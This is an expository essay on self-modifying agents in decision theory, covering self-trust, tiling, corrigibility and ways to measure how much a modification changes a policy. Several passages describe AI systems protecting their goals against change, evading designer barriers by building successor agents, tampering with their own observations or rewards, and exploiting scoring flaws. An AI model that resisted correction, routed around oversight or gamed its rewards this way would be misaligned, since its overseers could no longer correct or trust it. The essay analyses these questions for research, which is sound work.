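# Minimally modifying actions: how an agent can leave its own future policy as it is, and when it should

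## Agents that can change how they will later choose

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, a firm, or a chess program. Most of the theory takes the agent's way of choosing as given, but some agents can take actions that affect it. A program with access to its own source code can rewrite the part that makes its decisions. A person can give their car keys to a friend before drinking. An engineer who builds a machine to carry on her work settles many later decisions without changing herself.

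An agent that can change how it will later choose often has several ways to get what it wants now, and some may interfere with its later choices much more than others. Here, a *minimally modifying action* is the action, among those being compared, that changes the agent's future policy least by some stated measure. To say when an agent should prefer such an action, we need to explain what a policy is, what makes one policy better than another, and what it would mean for an agent to trust its later self.

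### Policies and what they are worth

A woman gets to work either by bicycle or by bus. Each morning she looks out of the window and sees either frost or no frost. What she sees is her *observation*, and how she then travels is her *action*. A *policy* is a rule that gives her action for every observation she might face, including those that never come up. One entry in the rule, such as "if there is frost, take the bus", is a *policy-point*. With two observations and two actions, she has four possible policies.

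To rank them she has to put a figure on how much she cares about the results, and a *utility function* does this by giving each outcome a number, higher for better. Say that a ride on a dry road is worth 10 to her, a ride on ice 2, and the bus 6 in any weather. The night before, she does not know what the morning will bring, so she multiplies each number by its probability and adds up. The sum is the policy's *expected utility*. If frost comes one morning in four, the four policies compare as follows (the figures are invented for the example):

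| No frost | Frost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| cycle | bus | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 |
| cycle | cycle | 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 |
| bus | bus | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 6 = 6 |
| bus | cycle | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 |

The usual defence of ranking things by expected utility is that an agent who departs from it can end up worse off by its own standards. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will pay for one journey after another and never end up better off. A theorem in economics, which Omohundro traced to von Neumann, says that an agent safe from this kind of loss must behave *as if* it maximised expected utility, for some utility function and some set of probabilities. The agent need not store these utilities or probabilities anywhere,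 and to say that a program "prefers" one action to another means only that it ranks the first higher.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use "observation" more broadly than in ordinary speech, to include an agent's memory. If the cyclist remembers a fall on the ice last week, that memory changes her observation, so she can respond differently without changing her policy. Learning from experience therefore needs no change of policy, as long as the policy already specifies what the agent does after learning.

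### Earlier and later selves

Demski and colleagues distinguish an *agent-moment*, which is an agent at the time of a single decision, from an agent over time, which is a collection of agent-moments grouped under one identity. The cyclist who chooses a policy on Tuesday evening and the cyclist who carries it out on Wednesday morning are two agent-moments of one agent over time. The earlier one *trusts* the later one if, given the chance to modify it, she does not prefer to. They add that a claim of trust holds only relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

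Whether an agent trusts its later self, under this definition, depends on which modifications are available. Suppose the cyclist knows that on working days she takes the bicycle without looking out of the window. She will then follow the second policy in the table, which is worth 8. Tonight she could lend the bicycle to a neighbour, which would put her on the bus in all weathers and lower the value to 6. If that is the only modification available, she will leave tomorrow's self alone, so by the definition she trusts it. Now suppose her housemate offers to hide the bicycle key if there is frost. That would change only the frost entry and raise the value to 9. She prefers this, so she no longer trusts tomorrow's self, even though the policy she would follow without the change is the same as before.

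Trust in this sense requires less than everyday trust. In the first case the cyclist trusted a self that she expected to blunder, because the only remedy was worse than the blunder. The definition also allows modifications that make no difference. If she could count on herself to look outside and take the bus when she saw frost, then accepting her housemate's offer and declining it would both be worth 9. She would have no *strict preference*, meaning she would rank neither option above the other. Trust would hold, and she might still accept the offer.

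The two agent-moments can belong to different agents. Demski and colleagues apply the definition to people deciding whether to rely on an AI system's choices and, in the other direction, to an AI system that is content to let people correct it or shut it down. The second case is an example of *corrigibility*, the property of not interfering when people set out to modify the system. In both cases they use "trust" as in the cyclist example, to mean that one decision-maker could alter another but, by its own ranking, has no wish to.

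### Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals

Much of the interest in machines that modify themselves goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which was published in the proceedings of an artificial intelligence conference in early 2008. Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless a designer counteracts them. One of these is to protect the system's own utility function.

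Changing its own software is an unusual action for a system because it affects everything the system does afterwards. A faster algorithm helps for the rest of the system's existence, so the system has a strong reason to look for one. A slight change to its goals lasts just as long, and could lead to an entire future of behaviour that is bad by its current goals. The system must decide whether to make a change before making it, so it can judge the change only by its present utility function, and almost any other utility function will score worse on that test. In the talk, Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books but adopts the goal of burning them at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. It would then fail at its original purpose and work against it. He added that later versions of the system will want to make changes of their own, so the system also has reason to state its goals clearly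 now, while it still can.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. First, a utility function might refer to itself. An agent whose utility is the length of time its stored utility function reads zero does best by overwriting that function. Second, storage might use so many resources that an agent gains by deleting parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. The third, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman and thought more interesting, arises in conflict. An agent can make a threat its opponent must believe by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge harms the agent, and letting the opponent see the addition. Omohundro thought the first two cases unlikely in practice. The third is harder to dismiss because deterrence is common, and it shows that an agent's present goals can give it a reason to acquire different ones.

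This argument makes two claims, and the first deserves more confidence. The first is that an agent will, with some exceptions, keep its present utility function if it foresees what a change will do to it and uses that function to score the result. This is close to a truism, and formal models support it. Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future in that way. The second claim is a prediction that nearly every sufficiently powerful system will become such an agent. Omohundro argues that competitors exploit whatever irrationality they can find, which pushes a system towards rational behaviour, and that a system examining its own design will remove weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, if doing so doesn't take too many resources. His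 argument doesn't establish how strong these pressures are or how soon they would act.

Omohundro's argument is also about goals rather than policies. His system would protect its utility function but readily rewrite nearly everything else, including the rules by which it acts. He doubted that designers could prevent this. If they blocked access to the machine code, the system would look for a way around the block. If they gave it a revulsion against altering itself, it might build a separate agent to run the altered computations, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and alter that. Whether or not he was right that barriers would fail, his examples are a problem for any definition of self-modification that covers only edits to an agent's own code.

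### Tiling

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), was the first attempt to prove that particular agents will keep their goals, rather than only argue for it in words. They modelled agents that approve the construction of other agents very like themselves, with similar goals, which approve others in turn, repeating like tiles on a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling more generally. They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. Earlier agent-moments then trust later ones with respect to modifications that could remove those properties.

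Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted something like mathematical proof because small risks add up over many modifications. If testing reduced the chance of a ruinous mistake to 1 in 100 for each change, independently of the others, the system would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power 100) of remaining intact after 100 changes, and less than a 1 per cent chance after 500. (These numbers are illustrative, not theirs.) A proof does not add this risk at each step, provided its axioms are true.

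They acknowledged that the draft had not been reviewed and that its agents were very far from realistic. They defended the work by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not get anyone close to building a chess computer, but a person who could not explain even that much would be confused about the game. In the discussion under the announcement, one reader objected that there were perhaps ten billion equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI, so work on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. The reply was that a definite model, even a wrong one, lets people say exactly what it cannot do. Later work gives this reply some support. The 2013 agents reasoned by logical proof and ran into a difficulty caused by Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In April 2013, shortly before the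 draft came out, Stuart Armstrong had observed that the theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities, but he did not prove that any such agent tiles. Demski and colleagues took up his observation and developed their own results for agents that maximise expected utility. This does not settle the reader's doubt about relevance to real machines, and Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they yield much practical advice.

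A property seldom tiles by itself. Suppose an agent avoids harming people and would refuse any change it believed would make it harmful. If it is free to become careless about how it forms beliefs, it may later accept a harmful change because it believes the change is safe. The argument that its harmlessness will last therefore depends on its carefulness lasting too. This is why Demski and colleagues prefer to ask whether the abstract description of a whole agent tiles, rather than a single desirable trait.

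### The Vingean principle

The *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, says that a theory of self-trust must allow that the earlier self cannot predict exactly what the later self will do. Demski and colleagues credit it to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Self-trust would be a small problem if the earlier self could predict every later choice, because it could then correct the ones it disliked.

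A robot with thirty on-off sensors could face more than a billion different observations, and a policy needs an entry for every one. No powerful agent can fill in such a table in advance, so it has to think when a situation arises, and it cannot have the results of that thinking beforehand. The problem is worse when the later self is more capable, which is usually the aim of self-improvement. In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this case, in which an agent must reason reliably about future versions of itself.

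We can know something about the quality of an agent's choices without knowing what they will be. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers. They did not know which moves the chess computer would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they could conclude that it would try competently to win. An agent that approves its own successor has to rely on the same kind of abstract knowledge.

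### Disagreement without a change of goals

So far, the worry has been that the later self might be careless or have acquired other goals. An earlier self can also object to a later self that shares its utility function and makes no mistakes. The cause is then the decision rule they both use. Under causal decision theory, an agent takes the action it expects to have the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, it takes the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, it chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in.

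Before a conflict, an agent may want it to be true that it would retaliate if attacked, since this could keep the peace. Once the other side has attacked, the deterrent has failed and retaliating would only make the agent worse off, so both causal and evidential decision theory advise against it, according to Demski and colleagues. The agent would therefore want to bind itself in advance to retaliate, even though its goals stay the same throughout. On the face of it, an updateless agent has no need to do this, because it already does what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Demski and colleagues regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to a different one. By that standard, causal decision theory fails in at least one case, Newcomb's problem, where an agent's reward depends on a prediction of its choice.

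### What "minimally modifying" leaves open

The discussion so far covers when an agent would rather change its later self than leave it alone, but not which change is the smallest. The literature has no settled definition of "minimally modifying". The working definition at the start didn't specify how to measure the size of a change, and the cyclist example shows that much depends on the measure chosen.

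One question is what counts as a modification. Lending out the bicycle might change her policy, or it might only change what she is able to do tomorrow. Another question is how to measure a modification's size. If she would otherwise cycle in all weathers, hiding the key changes one entry in her policy and lending the bicycle changes two. If she would have taken the bus in frost anyway, hiding the key changes no entry and lending the bicycle changes one. One could also weight each entry by how often it comes up, in which case the frost entry counts for a quarter and the other for three quarters. A third question is when a modification is worth making, since the smallest one available may do no good, and an agent that trusts its later self may have no reason to make any.

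## What counts as modifying one's future policy

When the cyclist lends out her bicycle, she may be changing her policy or only the situation she will face, depending on where one draws the line between the two. Two formal models make this line precise. In one, the agent chooses its entire next policy at every step. In the other, most actions leave the policy unchanged, but a few determine particular entries in it.

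### Choosing the next policy at every step

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) described agents that have no reason to deceive themselves about the state of the world, then asked whether such an agent might rewrite its goals and start deceiving itself. To answer this, he modeled agents that can alter themselves. An ordinary policy takes the agent's *history*, which is everything it has done and observed so far, and gives an action. Hibbard's policies give both an action and the policy the agent will use from then on. The agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing the policy it already has.

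Everitt and colleagues use a similar model but add a step. Their agent chooses an outward act together with the name of its next policy. A name might be the text of a computer program, and a fixed rule, such as the interpreter that runs the program, matches each name to a policy. They need names because no agent could choose from every possible policy. Suppose it could, and there were only ten policies. A history records which policies the agent has chosen, so there would be at least ten histories, and a policy must give a response to each one. With two possible responses, there would be at least 1,024 policies (2 to the power 10), which contradicts the assumption that there were ten. The same contradiction arises for any number of policies, even an infinite one, so some policies must lack names.

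Demski and colleagues give the example of a robot that can alter its own circuits with a soldering iron. Suppose it faces observation 1 and then observation 2, where it can do either b or c. Its present program, P, would do c, and another program, Q, would do b. If P responds to observation 1 with the pair (move the iron, Q), then Q is running by the time the robot reaches observation 2, and the robot does b. If P responds with (move the iron, P), the robot makes the same movements but goes on to do c. In this *naming model*, each response names an action and the policy that will run next. An agent that can name only its own policy is the ordinary agent of decision theory, which cannot modify itself.

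The naming model covers more than deliberate improvement. Everitt and colleagues start with the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. They also mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. All three cases change the agent's future policy, so all three count as modifications, even though the damage to the rover is not an improvement.

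A change of goals is also a modification, because later versions of the agent will act on the new goals. Conversely, an ordinary agent that could give itself any utility function could give itself any outward behaviour. This is because every policy it could follow is optimal under some utility function, such as one that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with the policy and none otherwise.

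### Forcing particular entries

In the naming model, the agent picks a whole policy each time, even if only one entry changes. Demski and colleagues instead model changes to individual entries. They start from a fixed set of actions and mark some as *self-modifying*. Each self-modifying action a has a list, mod(a), of the policy-points it forces. If mod(a) contains (observation 2, b), an agent that takes action a will do b at observation 2, whatever its policy specified there before. We call this the *forcing model*.

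Fixing the set of actions at the start is another way to avoid the paradox of the ten policies. If the model had to include an action for every possible modification, each new action would make new policies possible, and these would require further actions, without end. The drawback is that an agent in the forcing model can make only the modifications that someone has listed for it.

Every self-modifying action also has a *non-modifying counterpart*, written â, which looks the same from outside but forces nothing. For the robot, the counterpart of soldering is pretending to solder so well that no onlooker could tell the difference. In the naming model, the equivalent is the pair (move the iron, P), though Everitt and colleagues don't name such pairs. They assume that the agent's next observation cannot depend on how it has modified itself. In both models, then, an onlooker can detect a modification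 only through the agent's later actions.

### The effective policy

Counterparts allow a comparison between a policy that modifies itself and one that does not. Suppose a policy π takes the self-modifying action a at observation o. *Eliminating* that action gives a new policy, elim(π, o, a), which responds

- to o with the counterpart â;
- to each observation on the list mod(a) with the action forced there;
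- to every other observation as π does.

Repeating this elimination until the policy contains no self-modifying actions gives the *effective policy*, written eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π.

Suppose the robot's policy is to solder at observation 1 and do c at observation 2, and that soldering forces b at observation 2. Elimination replaces soldering with pretending, and c with b. No self-modifying action remains, so the effective policy is to pretend to solder at observation 1 and do b at observation 2. Under either policy, an onlooker would see the robot hold the iron to its circuits and then do b. If soldering and pretending are the only choices at observation 1, the robot has four possible policies:

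| Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| solder | c | pretend, then b |
| solder | b | pretend, then b |
| pretend | c | pretend, then c |
| pretend | b | pretend, then b |

The robot will never act on the c in the top row, because the soldering overrides it. The two policies at the bottom contain no self-modifying action, so each is its own effective policy.

Elimination can take several rounds. Suppose soldering at observation 1 forces the robot to install a software patch at observation 2, and the patch forces b at observation 3. Eliminating the soldering leaves a policy in which the robot still installs the patch. Eliminating the patch as well leaves one in which the robot pretends twice and then does b.

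For the two policies to behave alike, a forced observation must come up only after the action that forces it. The definition of elimination leaves this condition out, so whoever sets up the problem has to ensure it. Elimination changes the entry for observation 2 whether or not observation 1 ever occurs. If the robot sometimes reached observation 2 without observation 1, it would not have soldered on those occasions and would do c, while its effective policy would still do b. It helps that memory is part of the observation, because a robot that remembers observation 1 then has a different observation from one that doesn't. But the memory must not reveal whether the soldering was real, or a robot that only pretended to solder would reach a different observation 2.

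### Two cases with no single effective policy

Demski and colleagues have to assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy. They mention that this could fail if the order of elimination affects the result or if the process never ends. Adding a few more steps to the soldering iron example produces both failures.

For the first, suppose the robot solders at observation 1, which forces b at observation 3, and installs a patch at observation 2, which forces c there. Eliminating the soldering and then the patch leaves c at observation 3, while the opposite order leaves b. With a real robot we would expect the later change to win, but the forcing model doesn't represent time, so neither change is later. Demski and colleagues left time out on purpose, in keeping with updateless decision theory, which avoids relying on cause and effect. The naming model avoids this problem because each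 choice of policy replaces the one before. One remedy in the forcing model is to let observation 3 include a memory of which change came last, and to have each change force an action only at the version of observation 3 that follows it.

For the second, suppose that soldering at observation 1 forces the robot to install the patch at observation 2, and that installing the patch forces it to solder at observation 1. Eliminating the soldering leaves a robot that pretends to solder and then installs the patch. Eliminating the patch brings the soldering back. Eliminating the soldering again brings back the patch, and the cycle never ends. This doesn't happen to a real robot, because observation 1 is over by the time it installs the patch. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such cases stops an action from changing something the agent has already done, and so brings back a notion of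 time that they had hoped to do without. They are not convinced that they have found the best way to handle this.

One of the proofs uses a stricter rule. Each self-modifying action may force only one policy-point, at an observation other than its own, and the forced action may not be self-modifying. This rule excludes the endless loop, but also the harmless chain in which soldering led to a patch and the patch led to b. It does not exclude the clash at observation 3, where each change forces one ordinary action.

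### Learning and memory

Under both models, an agent can learn a great deal without modifying itself. Q-learning and SARSA are standard methods by which a program learns from rewards which action is best in each state of its surroundings. Everitt and colleagues say that the program's policy stays the same as it learns, although it would be natural to say that the policy changes, since the program keeps revising the action it takes in each state. On their account, the program follows a single policy whose input is the whole history, and the revisions are part of how that policy turns a history into an action. The forcing model gives the same result because memory in that model is part of the observation.

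Hibbard makes a similar point about an agent's beliefs about the world. The agent cannot use its existing predictions to show that a different way of predicting would be more accurate. It learns this by looking back over its history, and Hibbard's model of the agent already includes that kind of learning, so the agent needs no special action to change its beliefs.

Engineers use "self-modification" and "self-improvement" more broadly. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) lists prompts, code, tools, stored memories that the system looks up, and the choice of underlying model among the things that current systems revise. On the definitions above, a new stored memory is a new observation, while a rewrite of the code that decides how to use it can change the policy. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes systems whose behaviour produces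 their later training data from systems that directly edit their own components. It uses "policy" to mean what the system does with its present parameters and the software around them, so any retraining that alters its behaviour changes the policy. In the naming model, an agent that includes its training method from the start can go through all of its training under one policy, as with Q-learning. Both descriptions are consistent, but comparing claims about self-modifying systems requires knowing which one each writer is using.

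### Changing what one will observe

In doubtful cases, we can compare the action with its non-modifying counterpart, which has the same effects on everything outside the agent, so that the agent later faces the same observation. If the agent would respond the same way after either action, the original action did not change the policy. Neither paper proposes this test, but it follows from how Demski and colleagues define the counterpart. In the top row of the table, soldering changes the policy because a robot that only pretended to solder would do c.

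Suppose a woman sets an alarm for seven o'clock. Her policy is to get up if she hears a bell and to sleep on if she hears nothing. Setting the alarm changes what she does at seven by changing which of these entries she uses, but it doesn't change either entry, so her policy stays the same. An act with the same effects outside her would also make the bell ring, so she has nothing to pretend.

A note to oneself works the same way. Someone who writes "buy milk" and leaves it by the door changes what they will later observe, and their policy already specifies how they respond to it, which may be to ignore the note.

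The cyclist's loan is harder to classify because the answer depends on what her observation includes. If she observes only whether there is frost in the morning, lending the bicycle means she has to take the bus either way, and the loan is a modification with two policy-points on its list. If she also remembers the loan, or sees that the bicycle is gone, she faces a new observation at which cycling is not an available action. Her policy already specifies what she does at that observation. Demski and colleagues include memory in the observation and fix the available actions for each observation separately, so on their definitions the loan is not a modification. Handing one's car keys to a friend before drinking is not a modification either. The drinking itself might well be one, if it makes the drinker respond to the same events differently than she would have after alcohol-free drinks.

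This notion of modification is rather narrow. An agent with a strict rule against changing its policy could still hide information from its later self, take away its later self's options, or arrange for it to hear only what would make it act in a certain way.

An agent can also change what it observes without modifying its policy. Hibbard describes the *delusion box*, an idea of Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which lets an agent choose both an outward act and a function that alters its observations before they reach it. The agent chooses a pair, as in the naming model, but here the second item changes the policy's input rather than the policy itself. Everitt and colleagues likewise say that an agent which tampers with the evidence or rewards coming from its environment is not modifying itself. Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface. If it discovers and types a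 command that replaces its utility function with one that is always satisfied, it has modified itself. If it alters the chess software to report wins that never happened, it has changed only what it will observe, though it may stop playing good chess in either case.

### Where the policy ends

The test assumes that we already know which parts of the agent make up its policy, which may not be obvious for a program. Suppose a program follows whatever instructions are in a certain file. Writing to the file gives it as much control over its later behaviour as rewriting its code would. Yet we can also describe its policy as "follow the instructions in the file", and under that description the policy never changes.

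One could describe almost any program this way. A computer also stores code, so the rule that lasting internal state belongs to the observation would, taken literally, cover code as well. The agent's true policy would then be whatever runs the code, and rewriting the code would not modify it. Demski and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they picture self-modifying actions as edits to source code. But their definitions include no rule for telling code from memory, so whoever builds the model has to decide which is which.

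Whatever the decision, something has to stay fixed. Hibbard notes that in earlier work by Schmidhuber, and by Orseau and Ring, the agent changes its own program but runs it on hardware it cannot alter. In the naming model, the rule that matches names to policies stays fixed. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that in any self-modification, one part of a system modifies another and must itself stay unmodified at least while the change takes place. If so, "the agent modified itself" is always short for a statement about which part changed and which part did not.

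### Building a successor

An engineer who builds a machine to carry on her work and then goes home has the same policy as before. The machine is a change she made to the outside world, as a bridge would be. In the naming model, her action is an outward act paired with the policy she already has.

But this reading would defeat much of the purpose of the definition. Omohundro imagined a system that gets around its revulsion against altering itself by building a new agent. Under this reading, that system would not count as having modified itself. To cover this case, the definition has to treat the new agent's decisions as a continuation of the builder's.

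Both models can, to some extent, count building a successor as modifying one's future policy. If the builder shuts down once the successor is running, the successor's policy is the next policy in the naming model. If both go on running, the naming model has to treat one of them as part of the environment, because it has room for only one policy at a time. Demski and colleagues' definitions are more flexible. They let us group the successor's agent-moments with the builder's and list the successor's decisions among the policy-points that building it forces. The project description in *seeking collaborators*, a call for people to work on tiling, starts from the general case, in which a predecessor decides whether to modify a successor. The two are usually the same agent at different times.

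The counterpart is less clear for an engineer building a successor machine than for a robot with a soldering iron. If the engineer only pretended to build the machine, everyone would notice that it was missing. A better candidate is a machine that looks the same but makes every decision as she would. The modification then consists of the policy-points at which the real machine departs from her own policy, which is closer to what we want to know.

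### Commitments and rewrites that change nothing

Suppose the robot was going to do b at observation 2 anyway, and it solders its circuits to make sure of it, as in the second row of the table. In the forcing model the soldering is still a self-modifying action, because that label is attached to the action regardless of the agent's policy. But the policy and its effective policy differ only in that the robot solders under the first and pretends to under the second. In the naming model the robot names a policy with the same entry for observation 2, and if that is its present policy, it has not modified itself.

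The models differ here only over a label, since the robot does b whichever one we use. But the label matters when we measure the size of a modification. This commitment has size one if we count the entries it forces, but size zero if we count the entries it changes.

If a program rewrites itself to run faster but otherwise acts as before, no entry changes in the forcing model, so the list of policy-points can be empty. In the naming model, a policy gives the name of a next policy as well as an act. If the old and fast programs each always name themselves, they are therefore different policies even though their outward acts agree. Everitt and colleagues call such a rewrite a self-modification, and a potentially useful one, since it saves computing time without much effect on behaviour. Neither model represents the time an agent takes to think, so neither can show what the faster program gains.

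### What the models leave out

In the forcing model, every self-modification is certain to work, as Demski and colleagues point out, but real ones can fail. If the soldering succeeds nine times in ten, the robot will do b nine times in ten and c otherwise. A policy gives only one action for each observation, so no effective policy could match this. If the robot can tell whether the soldering worked, we can split observation 2 into two observations and force b only at the one that follows a success. If it can't tell, the model can't describe the case.

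A self-modifying action in the forcing model also cannot depend on the policy it modifies. For example, an agent might want to start treating strangers however it already treats friends. The model has no such action, because each list must specify exactly which action it forces. In the naming model, an agent could make this change, but only by naming the complete resulting policy.

The naming model errs in the other direction by letting agents make essentially any modification at any time. Everitt and colleagues admit that this overestimates what agents can do, but argue that an agent which declines to modify itself when it could do so freely will also decline when it has fewer opportunities. That argument is reasonable for the question they were asking, though the model is a poor guide to which modifications a given machine could carry out. They also assume that the agent knows what each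 action will do to its future policy, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. The Mars rover fits their definition of modification but hardly fits this assumption, because it presumably did not know what the rock would do to its computer.

The definitions also cover only changes that the agent makes to itself. Hibbard assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues set aside the case in which a designer changes the agent's utility function back. But much of today's software changes because someone else updates it.

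The idea of a counterpart also fails if other agents can read the program. In Omohundro's deterrence example, an opponent who can inspect the agent's code or circuits will not be fooled if the agent only pretends to have added a desire for revenge, so no non-modifying action looks the same from outside. The example therefore falls outside the forcing model, although it is one of the clearest cases in which an agent would gain by modifying itself.

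## What makes one modification smaller than another

The formal models of Everitt and colleagues and of Demski and colleagues only distinguish modifying from not modifying. In either model, a robot has modified itself whether it changes how it greets visitors or replaces its whole program. To say which modification is smaller, we need an ordering of modifications.

### Four orderings

We can compare what an agent will do after a self-modifying action with what it would have done after its non-modifying counterpart. The *changed points* are the policy-points where the two differ. If the action leads to further modifications, their effects count too, so the comparison is between effective policies.

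Neither paper ranks modifications by size, so the four orderings below are our own candidates:

- *Inclusion*: one modification is smaller than another if the other makes all the same changes and some more.
- *Count*: the smaller modification has fewer changed points.
- *Probability*: the smaller modification is the one whose changed points the agent is less likely ever to meet.
- *Expected loss*: the smaller modification lowers the agent's expected utility by less, according to its present utility function.

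Count and probability are close to a published measure. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies how much game-playing programs change as they learn. For policies that give one definite action in each state, it defines the distance between two policies as the share of states in which their actions differ. If every state has the same weight, this is the count divided by the number of states. If each state is weighted by how often the program visits it, the distance is closer to our probability.

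Suppose a delivery robot has one more trip to make and will see one of four things on the way. Modification X makes it drive a little too slowly when the path is clear. Modification Y makes it drive straight on in the other three cases. The figures are invented, and the losses are in units of the robot's utility.

| Observation | Probability | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear path | 0.90 | 0.1 | none |
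| pedestrian ahead | 0.07 | none | 10 |
| road closed | 0.02 | none | 10 |
| smoke | 0.01 | none | 10 |

Inclusion can't rank X and Y, because they have no changed point in common. X is smaller by count, with one changed point against three. Y is smaller by probability, since the robot has a 0.10 chance of meeting a point that Y changes and a 0.90 chance of meeting the one that X changes. X is smaller by expected loss, at 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 against 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 for Y.

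When inclusion ranks two modifications, count and probability never reverse the ranking, because adding changes can't lower the number of changed points or the chance of meeting one. Expected loss can reverse it. Suppose the robot sets a code whenever it locks its cargo box and enters the same code to open it. Changing only the code it sets is a smaller modification than changing both to the same new code, but it leaves the robot unable to open the box, while changing both loses nothing.

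### Counting depends on the description

Count and expected loss ordered X and Y the same way only because of how we divided up the observations. Suppose the robot also notices which of ten equally likely colours the nearest parked car has. "Clear path" then becomes ten observations, each with a probability of 0.09. X now has ten changed points and Y, if we leave its observations undivided, still has three, so Y is smaller by count, even though the robot behaves exactly as before. The other orderings don't change, because the ten probabilities still add up to 0.90 and the expected loss of X is still 0.09.

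Observations seldom have a natural division. Memory is part of the observation, so the robot faces a different observation for every past it might remember. Dividing the number of changed entries by the total doesn't help, since in this example the share that X changes rises from 1 in 4 to 10 in 13.

The size of an edit to the agent's code is a poor measure of how much the edit changes the agent's policy. Replacing "less than" with "greater than" in one line might reverse nearly every response, while rewriting thousands of lines for speed might change none. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic model would derive the modified policy-points from an understanding of what the edit does.

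People can badly misjudge such effects. Schaul and colleagues measured two programs that learn to play Atari video games with neural networks. A single learning update changed the preferred action in about 9 per cent of states for one program, which computed each update from 32 remembered moves, and in about 6 per cent for the other. When they asked more than 50 people who work with such programs how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states, the median answer was 1,000. These updates are ordinary learning rather than self-modification, but an agent that edited its own network could misjudge the size of its edits just as badly.

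### Chains of modifications

The size of a long series of changes can be measured as the distance between the first policy and the last, or as the sum of all the steps between. Schaul and colleagues calculate that a program making ten million updates, each of which changes its preferred action in about 10 per cent of states, changes its action in each state a million times on average. Yet the distance between its first and last policies can't exceed 1, which would mean a different action in every state. Much of the change evidently served no purpose, because the programs still changed their action in about 5 per cent of states per update when their play had stopped improving.

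Limiting the size of each modification doesn't limit the total change. An agent that may change 1 per cent of its policy's entries at a time could replace the whole policy in a hundred steps. Limiting how far each new policy may differ from the original would prevent this, though the agent could still alter itself and change back as often as it liked.

In the forcing model, a chain can also make a large modification look small. Suppose soldering forces a robot to install a patch, and the patch forces new responses at fifty other observations. Soldering directly forces only one policy-point, but up to 51 points change. We therefore compare effective policies.

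### Where a small change can lead

Until an agent reaches a point where its policy was changed, it does exactly what it would have done without the modification. The probability of ever reaching such a point is therefore the same under the old policy and the new one, as long as the agent's surroundings respond only to what it does. But this probability doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

A small change in an agent's actions can lead it into situations it would otherwise have avoided. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports this in a simulation where a program gives insulin to a diabetic patient. The program's designers care about the patient's health, but the score it learns from counts the cost of insulin. At each moment, the program learns to give slightly less insulin than a sensible starting policy would, and the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside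 the healthy range.

They compared two ways of keeping such a program close to its starting policy. One penalises differences in the actions it chooses, and the other penalises differences in its *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with earlier steps counting for more. Judged by the patient's health, the starting policy scored about −73,000 and a program with no penalty scored about −599,000. The program with the best penalty on actions roughly matched the starting policy's score, while the one with the best penalty on occupancy improved on it, scoring about −48,000.

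This method is for designers who want to restrain a program during training, but the distance would also work for an agent considering a change to itself. It would count the consequences of a change as part of the change's size. If a robot changes its response at one junction and spends the rest of its life in another city, counting changed responses gives a size of one, but the occupancy measure is almost entirely different. The distance between occupancy measures is more useful if the agent doubts that its policy is any good in the other city.

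Probability and expected loss also give no weight to a changed point that the agent is certain never to meet. Everitt and colleagues' proof that self-modification can be harmless covers only the histories an agent reaches, so the agent's later policies may act badly on the rest. This does no harm if the agent is right about which histories it will reach. If it is wrong, a count of changed points will still have included the change.

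### Size and quality

A different problem with expected loss is that a modification that improves the policy has a negative loss, so a complete and successful redesign would count as smaller than no change at all. Minimising expected loss is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and it reflects little of how much of the agent stays the same. Taking the absolute value of the expected loss would count gains as size too, but a gain at one observation could still cancel a loss at another.

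The other orderings measure size separately from quality, so a small modification may be bad and a large one good. An experiment in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows why penalizing size may therefore fail to select the best policy. In each of four small simulated worlds, it compares a safe but limited policy, a real improvement, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Each policy is ranked by its observed score minus a weighted penalty for its distance from the safe policy, measured by occupancy. The improvement ranks first only if the penalty is light enough for it to beat the safe policy and heavy enough for it to beat the exploit. In many cases no weight met both conditions. No weight can if the exploit has a higher observed score than the improvement and is no further from the safe policy.

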